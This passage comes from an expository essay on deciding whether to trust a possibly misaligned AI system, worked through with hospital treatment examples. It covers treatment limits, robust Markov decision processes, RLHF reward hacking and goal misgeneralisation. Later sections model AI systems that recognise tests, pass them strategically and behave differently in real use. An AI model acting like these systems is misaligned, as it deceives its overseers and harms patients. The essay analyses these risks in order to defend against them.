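so it should use the system exactly when α is greater than β. The joint version gives 90(2α − 1), which is positive when α is above 1/2. Separating the unknowns can change the decision in either direction. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.3, the separated value is +9 and the joint value is −18. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.7, the separated value is −9 and the joint value is +18.

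In this example, "unfavourable data" can mean the same thing for both systems. If no carrier benefits, a misaligned system can cause the full loss of 90, while an aligned system gains nothing, because the hospital was not going to treat the carriers anyway. This depends on the low base rate and on the hospital's freedom to treat no one. An aligned system with 400 places to fill gains a lot from learning which patients to avoid.

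The appendix therefore doesn't settle the matter for the later model, which has fixed treatment rates and allows any base rate. In June 2026, Fudenberg and Liang still listed separate frontiers for the two unknowns as future work and suggested α-MEU, the weighted rule described earlier, as one way to derive them.

### What each limit protects against

The next table shows the four payoffs for 900 patients in the younger group under different limits. The figures follow from the model's assumptions but do not come from either version of the paper. "Best inputs" means the most informative inputs the policy allows.

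| Policy | Aligned, useless inputs | Aligned, best inputs | Misaligned, useless inputs | Misaligned, best inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | +400 | −100 | −500 |
| Exactly 400 places | −44 | +400 | −44 | −400 |
| At most 400 places | 0 | +400 | −44 | −400 |
| At most 150 places, lower bound of 1/3 | 0 | +150 | −17 | −50 |

Without a limit, an aligned system with useless inputs treats no one, so the hospital loses nothing. A misaligned system treats everyone if its inputs are useless, and causes the full loss of 500, or 5/9 per patient, if they are perfect.

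Fixing the number at exactly 400 gains the hospital 100 points whenever the system is misaligned and loses it 44 points whenever the inputs are useless. If both are true, the net gain is 56 points. If the inputs are either perfect or useless and the chance of misalignment is 10%, the expected gain from protection against misalignment is 10 points, so fixing the number is worthwhile as long as the chance of useless inputs is below about 22%.

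But the hospital can avoid this loss. If it lets the system fill at most 400 places, an aligned system with useless inputs can leave them all empty. A misaligned system still fills them all, so the hospital keeps the same protection. The joint best and worst cases are +400 and −400 under both policies, so a hospital that looked only at those figures would have no reason to prefer either policy.

For patients aged 40 to 75, whose base rate is 7/10, the hospital needs a minimum number of treatments instead. If the inputs are useless, treating exactly 630 of the 900 patients yields +252, while treating everyone yields +360. A minimum of 630 lets an aligned system treat everyone in that case. A misaligned system with perfect inputs would otherwise treat only the 270 patients whom treatment would harm. The minimum forces it to also treat 360 whom treatment would help, which raises the payoff from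 −270 to +90.

A one-sided limit seems better than an exact rate whenever the hospital trusts an aligned system to detect when its inputs are useless. Fudenberg and Liang assume their system can do this, but the misinformed system from the first example can't, so letting it leave places empty wouldn't help.

Restricting the inputs has a different drawback, which appears when the system is aligned and the inputs are good. In that case, the policy with 150 places scores 250 points lower than a plain maximum of 400. When a misaligned system has good inputs, the policy scores 350 points higher. None of the limits in the table makes useless data more useful; at best, they keep an aligned system from doing harm with it.

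Safeguards for advice and for permitted actions also tend to protect against one unknown only if the hospital knows something about the other. A trust region limits what a misaligned adviser can do, but the hospital has to know what honest reports are worth. The random delegation rule of He and colleagues works when the distribution of needs is unknown, but the hospital has to know an upper limit on the system's bias. A hospital that combines two safeguards should check that they don't both rely on the same fact.

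Which unknown is ambiguous also affects whether the principal should share information. Dworczak and Smolin note that their principal would never choose to show the adviser her private evidence, because she knows what the adviser's signals mean and can combine them with her evidence herself. Fudenberg and Liang's hospital can't interpret a scan, so it has to give the scan to the system to benefit from it.

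### One set of data or two

Suppose the hospital trusts a figure for α but wants a guarantee that holds for every possible relation between inputs and success. The size of the guarantee depends on whether the data can differ between an aligned system and a misaligned one.

If Nature chooses the data after the system's type is settled, the worst case combines useless inputs for an aligned system with perfect inputs for a misaligned one. With exactly 400 places, the guarantee is

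−44α − 400(1 − α).

At α = 0.8, this is −116. But the relation between scans and outcomes is usually a medical fact that doesn't depend on which system the hospital bought. The same distribution must then apply to both types, and the worst one is slightly harder to find.

Sort the 900 patients by the success rate that their inputs indicate. A misaligned system treats the bottom 400 and an aligned one treats the top 400, which leaves 100 in the middle. Let B be the number of beneficiaries in the bottom 400 and T the number in the top 400. The success rate in the middle is no higher than at the top, so the middle contains at most T/4 beneficiaries. There are 400 beneficiaries altogether, so

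T + T/4 + B ≥ 400, which means T ≥ 320 − 0.8B.

The expected number of treated patients who benefit is therefore at least

α(320 − 0.8B) + (1 − α)B = 320α + (1 − 1.8α)B.

If α is above 5/9, the term in brackets is negative and the worst case has the largest possible B. B is largest when the inputs are useless, because the bottom 400 can't do better than average. If α is below 5/9, the worst case has B = 0. The inputs then identify 400 patients who certainly won't benefit but don't distinguish between the other 500, each of whom has an 80% chance of benefiting. A misaligned system treats those 400, while an aligned system treats 400 of the others, of whom 80 don't benefit, so it gains 240 points instead of 400.

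So the worst data change from useless inputs to inputs that reveal only failures once the probability of misalignment exceeds 4/9. The table compares the guarantees, which again are not calculations from the paper.

| α | One distribution for both types | A different distribution for each type |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −44 | −80 |
| 0.8 | −44 | −116 |
| 0.5 | −80 | −222 |
| 0.3 | −208 | −293 |

All of these are below the default payoff of 0, so a hospital that considers only the worst data would not use the system with exactly 400 places. The order of events can change the decision of a hospital that also gives some weight to good data. Suppose α is 0.8 and the hospital weights the worst data by 3/4 and the best data by 1/4. With a single distribution, the best data are perfect inputs, which yield 0.8 × 400 − 0.2 × 400 = 240. The hospital's score is 0.25 × 240 − 0.75 × 44 = +27, so it uses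 the system. If the data can differ by type, the best case is perfect inputs for an aligned system and useless ones for a misaligned system, which yields 311. The score is 0.25 × 311 − 0.75 × 116 = −9, so the hospital rejects the system. Allowing at most 400 places, instead of exactly 400, makes both scores positive, at +45 and +18.

A single distribution seems the right assumption when the hospital has chosen the inputs itself and knows of no connection between the data and the system's objective. It is too optimistic when the same cause could affect both. For example, a vendor that profits from failed treatments might also choose which scans the system receives. Distribution shift within a hospital can also both change what the inputs mean and bring out a wrong goal. The calculation with a different distribution for each type allows for any such connection, so its guarantee holds even if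 the hospital does not know how the two unknowns are related.

A connection between a system's objective and its abilities can matter just as much. In one application, Bergemann and colleagues find that evaluations can screen out misalignment if more capable agents are less biased, but achieve nothing if those agents are more biased.

### Which unknown to study first

The earlier forecasting problem shows how a principal can decide which unknown to investigate. Like the original problem, this calculation is an illustration and isn't taken from a paper. The hospital again knows only that q, the chance that the adviser's signal is right, is between 0.7 and 0.95, and that α is between 0.6 and 0.9. If it knew both values, it would move its forecast from 1/2 towards the reported answer by t = k, where k = (α − 1/2)(2q − 1).

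Suppose a study showed that one of the unknowns was in the middle of its range. If the hospital learned that α was 0.75, k would lie between 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 and 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. If it learned that q was 0.825, k would lie between 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065 and 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.26. The maxmin choice of t is the lowest possible k, and the guaranteed saving is the square of that value.

| Still ambiguous | Range of k | Maxmin t | Guaranteed saving, in thousandths |
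|---|---|---|---|
| α and q | 0.04 to 0.36 | 0.04 | 1.6 |
| α only | 0.065 to 0.26 | 0.065 | 4.2 |
| q only | 0.10 to 0.225 | 0.10 | 10.0 |

The hospital should study the system's alignment first, because learning α multiplies the guarantee by about six, while learning q multiplies it by less than three. This is because k is a product, and its α factor grows more than its q factor. Moving α from the bottom of its range to the middle multiplies α − 1/2 by 2.5, from 0.1 to 0.25. The same move for q multiplies 2q − 1 by only about 1.6, from 0.4 to 0.65.

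Minimax regret leads to the same advice. The largest regret is 25.6 thousandths when both α and q are unknown. It falls to 9.5 if the hospital learns q and to 3.9 if it learns α. A Bayesian with independent uniform priors would also study α first, since learning it adds 3.2 thousandths to the saving on average, compared with 1.3 for q.

Which unknown to study first depends on their ranges, though. If the hospital already knew that α was between 0.8 and 0.9, the guarantee would start at 14.4 thousandths. Learning that α was 0.85 would raise it to 19.6, while learning instead that q was 0.825 would raise it to 38.0. A hospital that has good evidence about a system's objective but is about to use it on unfamiliar patients should study the data first.

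A strict maxmin principal, who judges each study by its worst possible result, would never pay for either one. A study of α might find that it is 0.6, and a study of q might find that it is 0.7. The hospital already assumes these values, so its guarantee would stay at 1.6. The comparison is useful only to a principal who gives some weight to better findings, even if they use a worst-case rule for the final decision.

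The hospital may not need to separate the unknowns. If it can check enough past reports against outcomes, it learns how often the reports are right, which is 1/2 + k. If they are right 66% of the time, k is 0.16, and the hospital should choose t = 0.16 whether α is 0.9 and q is 0.7, or α is about 0.68 and q is 0.95. The difference between these cases matters when something is about to change. A better scanner that raises q to 0.95 would increase k to 0.36 in the first case and leave it at 0.16 in the second. Past accuracy is also a poor guide if the system might start to behave differently.

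For the younger patients, the choice of limit affects which study is worth more. Suppose the inputs are equally likely to be perfect or useless, whichever type of system the hospital has, and α is 0.8. With at most 400 places, learning the system's type is worth 44 points on average, because the hospital can then avoid a misaligned system. Learning whether the inputs are useful is worth only 4 points, because useless inputs do harm only if the system is also misaligned. With exactly 400 places, useless inputs always lose the hospital 44 points, so learning whether the inputs are useful is worth 22. If α were above 0.9, the hospital with exactly 400 places should study its data first.

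Below an α of 1/2, a study of the data alone has no value in this example, because the hospital would still expect to lose by using the system even if the study showed that the inputs were perfect. The type of delegation also matters. Herrmann and colleagues derive a strict condition for universal delegation, so a principal considering open-ended authority should give priority to the system's values. For a single kind of decision, measuring accuracy may be more useful.

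These comparisons assume that the two studies are equally expensive and that the hospital can do them in either order. But it may have to study the data before it can learn much about the objective. While nobody knows how carriers respond to treatment, the hospital can learn little about the system's motives from a list of 90 carriers. Once the hospital finds that the treatment works for only 2/9 of carriers and gives the system that figure, the same list is much harder to explain as an honest mistake.

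## Training a policy when rewards and environments are both uncertain

So far the hospital has been setting limits on a finished system. If it trains the system itself, or can tell the developer how to, it can also prepare the system for both kinds of uncertainty. Training by trial and error needs a reward, a numerical score that represents the hospital's objective, and an environment, which determines what follows from each action. Either may be wrong. Researchers have mostly studied the two problems separately, but a system that can withstand errors in one may be more vulnerable to errors in the other.

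### Decisions that affect later decisions

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process. At each step the patient is in some state s, the system takes an action a and earns a reward r(s, a), and the patient moves to a new state s′ with transition probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, which is below 1. A policy gives an action for every state, and the best policy satisfies the Bellman equation

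V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)],

where V(s) is the highest expected total from state s onwards.

In a robust Markov decision process, the principal knows only that each transition distribution lies in some set C(s, a), such as all distributions within a certain distance of an estimate. The idea dates from 1973, but the standard version comes from two papers of 2005, one by Garud Iyengar and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. The system maximises its worst-case total, and the equation becomes

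V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ × min over P in C(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V(s′)].

As Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a computer can solve this equation much like the ordinary one. It starts with any guess for V, computes the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ.

Suppose the hospital is training a system to choose one of three drugs for a patient. In this illustration, each day of illness scores −1, or as low as −1.6 if the side effects trouble patients more than the hospital thinks. Every day after recovery scores 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If a drug gives a daily chance of recovery p and a daily score of −c during illness, its value for a sick patient is V = −c + 0.9(1 − p)V, which simplifies to V = −c/(0.1 + 0.9p).

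| Drug | Daily chance of recovery | Daily score while ill | Value on best estimates | Value under worst transitions | Value under worst rewards | Value if both are worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, perhaps only 0.2 | −1, perhaps −1.6 | −1.82 | −3.57 | −2.91 | −5.71 |
| B | 0.4 | −1, perhaps −1.6 | −2.17 | −2.17 | −3.48 | −3.48 |
| C | 0.4, perhaps only 0.2 | −1 | −2.17 | −3.57 | −2.17 | −3.57 |

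The hospital would choose drug A based on its best estimates. A system trained to be robust to uncertainty in the transitions chooses B, and one trained to be robust to uncertainty in the rewards chooses C. Repeating the calculation with the worst transitions gives −1, −1.54 and −1.83 in the first three rounds and settles at −2.17, the value of B.

Switching from A to B removes the risk of a slow recovery, but a mistake about side effects then does more harm. The worst value under uncertain rewards falls from −2.91 to −3.48 because patients stay on B longer than they would on A at its estimated recovery rate. A hospital told that a system is "robust" should therefore ask which unknown the developers varied.

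### When one unknown affects several states

The robust equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action. This gives the right answer if the ambiguity set is rectangular, meaning that Nature's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choice for any other. The name comes from the rectangle, in which any permitted x can be paired with any permitted y.

A known overall success rate is incompatible with a rectangular uncertainty set, which lets each group's success rate vary independently. Suppose a treatment works for exactly 70% of 180 patients, half of whom carry a marker. If it works for a share s of carriers, it must work for a share 1.4 − s of the others, so each share lies between 0.4 and 1. With a payoff of +1 for each success and −1 for each failure, treating everyone yields 126 − 54 = 72 whatever s is. But a rectangular set allows a share of 0.4 in both groups,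 which would make the payoff 72 − 108 = −36. A system trained to maximize its worst-case payoff therefore learns to treat no one and forgoes a certain gain of 72.

Restoring the link between states is hard. Grand-Clément shows that the robust equation gives the correct guarantee for every choice of rewards, starting point and discount factor only if the set, expanded to include all mixtures of its members, separates by state. For other sets, even finding the worst case for one given policy can be NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently.

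A weaker form of rectangularity lets Nature choose separately for each state but links the actions within a state. Suppose one of two drugs always works and the other never does, but the hospital doesn't know which. If Nature can choose separately for each drug, both might fail, so the guaranteed success rate is zero. The weaker form can preserve the fact that exactly one drug works, so the system can guarantee a success rate of one half by tossing a coin to pick the drug.

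The system could do even better by remembering past results. Grand-Clément gives an example in which a policy tries one action, sees whether it worked, and then makes the right choice every time. But if the hospital must also allow for the possibility that both drugs work half the time, remembering no longer improves the guarantee. More generally, *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) notes that under rectangularity the decision-maker faces the same uncertainty on every return to a state. This makes the calculation easier, but gives a system trained this way little reason to learn from its patients.

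### A set of possible reward functions

Uncertainty about rewards is easier to handle than uncertainty about transitions. If the hospital knows the transition probabilities, it can calculate how often a policy will take each action in each state. The expected total reward is the sum of each frequency times its reward. A change in one reward therefore changes the total by a proportional amount, whereas a change in one transition probability alters how often the patient reaches every later state. This is why Grand-Clément does not need to assume rectangularity when only the rewards are uncertain. If the hospital can list the reward functions it considers possible, a standard linear program finds the policy with the best worst case, even if the errors in the rewards have a common cause.

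When both are uncertain, the difficulty can return in a worse form because the policy's payoff contains products of unknown probabilities and unknown rewards. If rewards depend on the next state and the uncertainty set links them to the transitions, evaluating one policy can be NP-hard even when the set separates by state. The hospital can avoid this by letting Nature choose rewards and transitions independently for each state and action, as in the drug example, but this loses information about any link between them.

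The hospital also has to find the set of possible reward functions. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats the reward a designer wrote as evidence about the true reward, given the environment the designer had in mind. Suppose a designer gives one point for each discharge and tests this on a ward where nobody who went home still needed oxygen. The designer would have seen the same good behaviour whatever the true value of discharging patients who still need oxygen, so the score is no evidence of that value. On a new ward with such patients, the value is highly uncertain, so a cautious system avoids discharging them.

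*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to be cautious. The system can maximise its worst-case reward for each state or for a whole course of action, or compare each reward with that of a baseline. The baseline matters because adding a constant to one candidate reward can otherwise change the worst-case choice. Suppose action X scores 3 under one candidate reward and −2 under another, while Y scores 1 under both. Y has the better worst case, so the system chooses it. Adding 10 points to both actions under the second candidate doesn't change their ranking under that candidate, but the worst cases become 3 for X and 1 for Y, so the system chooses X. Measuring every score as an improvement over the default action prevents this change.

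### Pessimism about learned rewards

Developers of language models often can't write down a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses with high predicted rewards. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the language model finds responses that the reward model overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats this as decision-making with a misspecified objective. The reward model has to be accurate on the responses the language model learns to produce during training, which may be very different from the ones people compared.

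Searching for high scores magnifies a small error. Suppose 0.1% of responses exploit a flaw and get the highest possible score. If the system generates 100 responses and returns the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N, the chance that it returns one of these is about 9.5%. With 1,000 responses, the chance is 63%.

One defence is to train several reward models and be cautious where they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a single formula for this. In the notation used earlier for multiplier preferences, the cautious reward of a response is

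−θ ln(average of e^(−r/θ)),

where the average is over the rewards r that the models predict. The formula can be derived by letting Nature reweight the models and charging it θ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When θ is very large, the result is the ordinary average. When θ is close to zero, it is the lowest prediction. In between, it is roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2θ, a rule that developers had previously used as a separate method.

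Suppose three models all give an ordinary response a reward of 5, and give a strange one 9, 8 and 1. The strange response has the higher average, 6, but its cautious reward is about 5.3 at θ = 10 and 3.1 at θ = 2, so the system switches to the ordinary response once θ falls below about 6.8. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes caution to the extreme by using the lowest of several reward estimates for each response. It also penalises the language model for moving away from a reference model.

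None of this helps if all the models make the same mistake. If their three predictions for the strange response were 9, 8.5 and 8, that response would win at every θ. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that some failures are common to all the models in an ensemble even when their pretraining differed. Adding models soon stops helping when their errors are correlated. If each model's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.6, and no number of models can reduce it below 0.5. This calculation may be too optimistic, because it describes typical errors, while training steers the language model toward responses that produce unusual ones.

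*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) penalises unfamiliar responses instead of relying on disagreement. It adapts an exploration technique in which one network learns to copy the output of a random network on familiar inputs, so its copying errors are larger on unfamiliar ones. The original technique adds these errors to the reward to encourage exploration, whereas this method subtracts them. The paper proves that this improves on ordinary best-of-N in a simplified model, which it doesn't present as a realistic description of language. Unfamiliar responses can also be good, so the method must lose some improvements when it avoids exploits.

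Quantilisation, which picks at random from the best-looking ordinary actions, needs no estimate of where the reward is wrong. Picking from the top tenth can multiply the average harm from errors in the score by at most ten, and picking from the top hundredth by at most 100. *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* points out that the method gives no clear guidance on how far to narrow the choice, and someone who sees better results each time may keep narrowing it. One of the ordinary actions might also be to build a system that maximises the score without restraint.

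### Robust training on human preferences

Language-model developers can also train without a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 make DPO robust to shifts in its data, but they differ in what they allow to shift.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) varies the prompts users give the model but keeps the preferences for each prompt fixed. Its DPO method allows any prompt distribution within a set total-variation distance of the training data, which limits how much probability can move from some prompts to others. If 20% of training prompts concern emergencies and the limit is 10 percentage points, training must account for emergencies making up as much as 30% of prompts.

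*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead holds the prompts and responses fixed and varies how likely people are to prefer each response. The paper argues that more data is unlikely to remove this uncertainty, because human preferences are noisy and developers often use other AI systems to judge the responses.

Suppose 80% of people prefer response 1 to response 2. DPO raises a margin m between the responses until 1/(1 + e^(−m)) equals 0.8, which gives m = ln 4, or 1.39. If the true share could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, the worst case for any positive margin is 70%, and the best margin falls to ln(7/3), or 0.85. If the range includes 50%, the best margin is zero and the model learns no preference between the two. Varying the share of emergencies, by contrast, doesn't change the best margin for any prompt. It matters only if the model can't reach the best margin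 on every prompt, or if training stops before it does.

In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) address preferences that differ between regions and groups or change over time. They develop two methods, one based on the Wasserstein distance and the other on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and report that both substantially improve alignment on benchmark data when preferences shift. The methods don't set separate limits on changes in prompts and changes in preferences.

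*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) sets a separate radius for changes in the mix of user groups, in prompts and in preferences. A developer with reliable data on prompts but poor data on preferences can therefore be cautious only about preferences. However, the ambiguity set is rectangular, so all three can take their worst values together. This assumption is right if the same new users bring both unfamiliar prompts and different preferences. Otherwise, it could make the model more cautious than necessary.

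All of these DPO methods treat what happens after the model responds as fixed. A comparison can show that doctors prefer one treatment plan to another, but not whether the plan would work at a different hospital, because the loss contains no transition probabilities. In the drug example, preference training can make a system robust to errors about side effects without making it more robust to errors about recovery.

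### How a change of environment exposes a wrong goal

The methods so far deal with errors in the reward. A system trained on a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal and pursue it capably, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. The system learns the wrong goal during training, and a new environment reveals it.

The best-known example is the coin-collecting agent described at the start, from the 2022 conference paper *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The game, CoinRun, gave 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end. "Reach the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so no measurement on those levels could have distinguished them.

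In another experiment in the same paper, an agent trained with a reward for reaching a yellow line was then given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The agent had learned the wrong goal if the designers wanted it to reach lines, but not if they wanted it to reach yellow things, and the training reward is consistent with either.

More varied training helped in CoinRun, where placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and found that the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. The problem was easy to fix because the researchers knew which feature the agent had wrongly relied on. A hospital might not know that its system had learned to rely on a scanner's serial number or the time of day.

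### Training where the regret is largest

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy that doesn't require this knowledge. They call the unintended goal a proxy, and they call a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the proxy there would perform poorly on the true goal. Their method varies the environment and holds the reward fixed.

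Ordinary training maximises the average score, which gives little weight to rare levels. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, only 1% of training levels are distinguishing, and training stops once the agent is within 0.02 of the best possible average. An agent that always pursues the proxy gets the best possible score in 99% of levels and loses at most 1 point in each of the rest. Its average loss is at most 0.01, so training can stop while the agent still pursues the proxy. If every level in use were distinguishing, the same agent could lose 1 point in every level.

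Minimax regret measures an agent by its largest regret, which is the furthest it falls short of the best possible score in any level. The agent can see which level it is in, so an ideal agent would have no regret in any of them. An agent within 0.02 of this ideal therefore has a regret of at most 0.02 in every level, and its average regret is at most 0.02 for any mix of levels.

Maxmin would not work as well here. If some mazes have no path to the goal, every agent scores 0 in its worst maze, so maxmin gives no reason to prefer one agent to another. Those mazes don't affect a comparison based on regret, because every agent has zero regret in a maze where no agent could have done better.

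The researchers tested the idea in three simple maze games. In one, a mouse earned a reward for reaching cheese that was usually in the top-left corner. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels but 10 keys and 3 chests in the test levels. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with 0% and 100% for comparison. All test levels were distinguishing levels.

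With ordinary training, about 10% of levels had to be distinguishing for the agents to learn the right goal in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. The regret-based methods approximated a search for the worst level by keeping a store of levels where the agent seemed to fall furthest short and training on those more often. In the corner game, all of these methods learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced combination, which also edited levels and knew the best possible score in each, was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested.

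Knowing the best possible score made a large difference. In a maze, a computer can find the shortest route and calculate that score exactly. When the methods didn't have this calculation, they had to use the highest score the agent had achieved. In the key game, the agent rarely opened many chests by chance in distinguishing levels, so its regret there was underestimated. The level-editing method then did worse than ordinary training. A hospital would have the same difficulty, since it seldom knows how well a patient would have done under the best treatment.

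The method also works only if distinguishing levels exist and the reward is correct in them. When the original training data had no such levels, it succeeded only if its edits could create them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the reward is reliable in these cases, but acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong exactly there. In the oxygen example, a search for high regret could find patients who still need oxygen, but if the written score gives a point for discharging them, training on them would strengthen the wrong behaviour. The hospital would need to correct the reward first, or use a set of possible rewards for those patients.

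### What a robust objective leaves open

Minimax regret guarantees how the agent behaves in the levels that training covers, but it doesn't show that the agent has adopted the training objective. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about ordinary training, and the point still applies when the objective is made robust. An agent that wants the cheese can have the same regret in every maze as one that wants something else but has learned that reaching the cheese is rewarded.

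The difference matters only if the system meets situations missing from the training levels. Suppose the billing system from the first example can distinguish real cases from simulated ones by the date format on a patient's file. If every training file has the simulated format, the system could choose the right patients in training and the most profitable ones in real use, and still have no regret in training. Varying diseases, scanners and success rates wouldn't expose this, because the date format would stay the same.

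Low measured regret is also weaker evidence than the theorem may suggest. The theorem assumes a search that finds the worst level, but in practice low regret means only that a particular search didn't find a bad one. In the key game, the search went wrong because it couldn't identify which levels were bad.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues are hopeful that more capable AI systems will also be better at finding such levels. This seems plausible when a computer can check the true score, as in a maze. It is less reassuring when the search depends on a learned reward model, because a better search would also find more of that model's errors. The researchers also repeat the earlier warning that greater capability can make a wrong goal more harmful, so the hospital should still limit how many patients the system may treat.

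## Testing the system and revising the policy

A hospital that has chosen its limits still needs a value for α, and its first value may be little better than a guess. It can revise that value based on tests before use and results afterwards. The more often a misaligned system would produce a clean test record, the weaker that record is as evidence of alignment.

### How far a passed test raises α

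Suppose α starts at 0.8 and an aligned system always passes. A misaligned system passes each test with probability q, independently of the others, so it passes n tests in a row with probability qⁿ. After n passes, Bayes's rule gives a new value of

α / [α + (1 − α)qⁿ].

If q is 0.9, a misaligned system has a 35% chance of passing ten tests, and ten passes raise α to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.35), or 0.92. If q is 1, α stays at 0.8 after any number of passes. A hospital that knows only that q lies between 0.9 and 1 can only place α between 0.80 and 0.92 after ten passes.

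The bottom of that interval is the value the hospital started with, so if it always acts on the lowest α it can't rule out, no number of passes will change its decision. This is harmless in the case of the 900 younger patients and a fully informed system, where the hospital should follow the system at any α above 0.56 and both ends of the interval lead to the same decision. But if each failed treatment loses 5 points instead of 1, the threshold is 25/29, or about 0.86, which falls inside the interval. The hospital would then gain more from learning about q than from running more tests. If it could establish that q is at most 0.99, 100 passes would raise α to at least 0.92.

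The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose a misaligned system has a 0.5 probability of recognising the whole set of tests and passing them all, and otherwise passes each one with probability 0.8. Its average pass rate is still 0.9, but ten passes now raise α only to 0.88, and no number of passes can raise it above 0.89.

Failures are harder to interpret when aligned systems also make mistakes. If an aligned system never fails, one failure reduces α to zero. If an aligned system fails 5% of tests and a misaligned one fails 10%, one failure lowers α from 0.8 to 0.67.

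### Tests that the system cannot tell from real work

A system that plans ahead may control how often it passes tests. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, imagine a company that runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant before using it 10,000 times. The company rejects the assistant if any test reveals insecure code, and it starts with a 50% probability that the assistant is misaligned. If a misaligned assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time, whether or not it is being tested, passing every test reduces that probability to less than 1 in 20,000, but the probability stays at 50% if a misaligned assistant recognises every test and writes secure code for it.

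Suppose the assistant can't tell tests from real work. It gains 1 each time it writes insecure code in real use, and gains nothing from secure code or from rejection. Its best plan is to write insecure code about once in 1,000 tasks, which gives it a 37% chance of passing. A clean record lowers the probability of misalignment only to about 27%. But a misaligned assistant that passes will write about 10 insecure programs in 10,000 uses, compared with 10,000 if it had recognised the tests.

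Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, call these two benefits screening (catching misaligned systems in tests) and disciplining (making the ones that pass behave better). In their model, the principal (here, the hospital) runs N tests and wipes the system's memory after each, so the system knows the rules but not whether its current task is a test. An aligned system always makes the good choice, which for the hospital means picking a patient who will benefit. In real use, a misaligned system gains R from a bad choice and loses 1 from a good one. It gets 0 if the hospital rejects it.

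Suppose the hospital uses the system only if every test result is good. A misaligned system that makes the good choice with probability g has an expected payoff of

gᴺ × [R(1 − g) − g] = gᴺ × [R − (R + 1)g].

It faces a trade-off because a higher g makes it more likely to pass but gives it less of what it wants afterwards. The slope of its payoff is zero at

g = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

The table applies this formula to a hospital with a starting α of 0.8.

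| R | g with 10 tests | Chance that a misaligned system passes all 10 | α after 10 clean tests | α after 100 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.04% | 0.9999 | almost 1 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 13% | 0.97 | almost 1 |
| 99 | 0.90 | 35% | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The last row reproduces the first calculation in this section, with q = 0.9. With ten tests, g stays below 10/11 however large R is, so a misaligned system passes them all at most 39% of the time. Ten clean tests therefore raise α to at least 0.91, and the hospital doesn't need to know R. The exception is a misaligned system that would rather make good choices than face rejection. It passes every test, but Chen and colleagues show that the hospital can then get it to behave well in real use too.

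With the hospital's scores of +1 and −1, even a misaligned system can be worth using if R is above 1. Suppose R is 9 and the hospital runs a large number of tests, accepting any system whose share of good choices reaches a cutoff just under 90%. A misaligned system will do barely better than the cutoff, for an average payoff of about 0.8. With α at 0.8, the hospital expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 per task, compared with only 0.8 if it identified and rejected every misaligned system.

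This requires the hospital to keep its word. A system that makes good choices 85% of the time is still worth using, so the hospital will be tempted to accept it. If the system predicts that the hospital will accept 85%, it has less incentive to reach 90%. Chen and colleagues prove that a principal who can't commit in advance can never do better than perfect screening.

A hospital that can't wipe the system's memory could run a random number of tests. If every number from 0 to 99 is equally likely and R is small, a misaligned system's best plan is to misbehave at once, so it escapes detection only when the draw is 0. But the hospital would then have to use an untested system, and a worried hospital would rather break the rule and test it. If the hospital can't commit to following the draw, such tests are worthless, because a misaligned system can behave well until the longest possible series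 of tests is over.

### What the system may notice

Chen and colleagues prove that, even with some leaks, screening becomes perfect as the number of tests grows if everything the system might notice in real use also turns up in tests with at least some minimum probability. Suppose the system recognises 90% of tests for certain, but the other 10% look exactly like real work. If R is 9, a misaligned system passes 100 of these tests about as often as it would pass ten tests that all look like real work. The hospital therefore has to run ten times as many tests to screen equally well.

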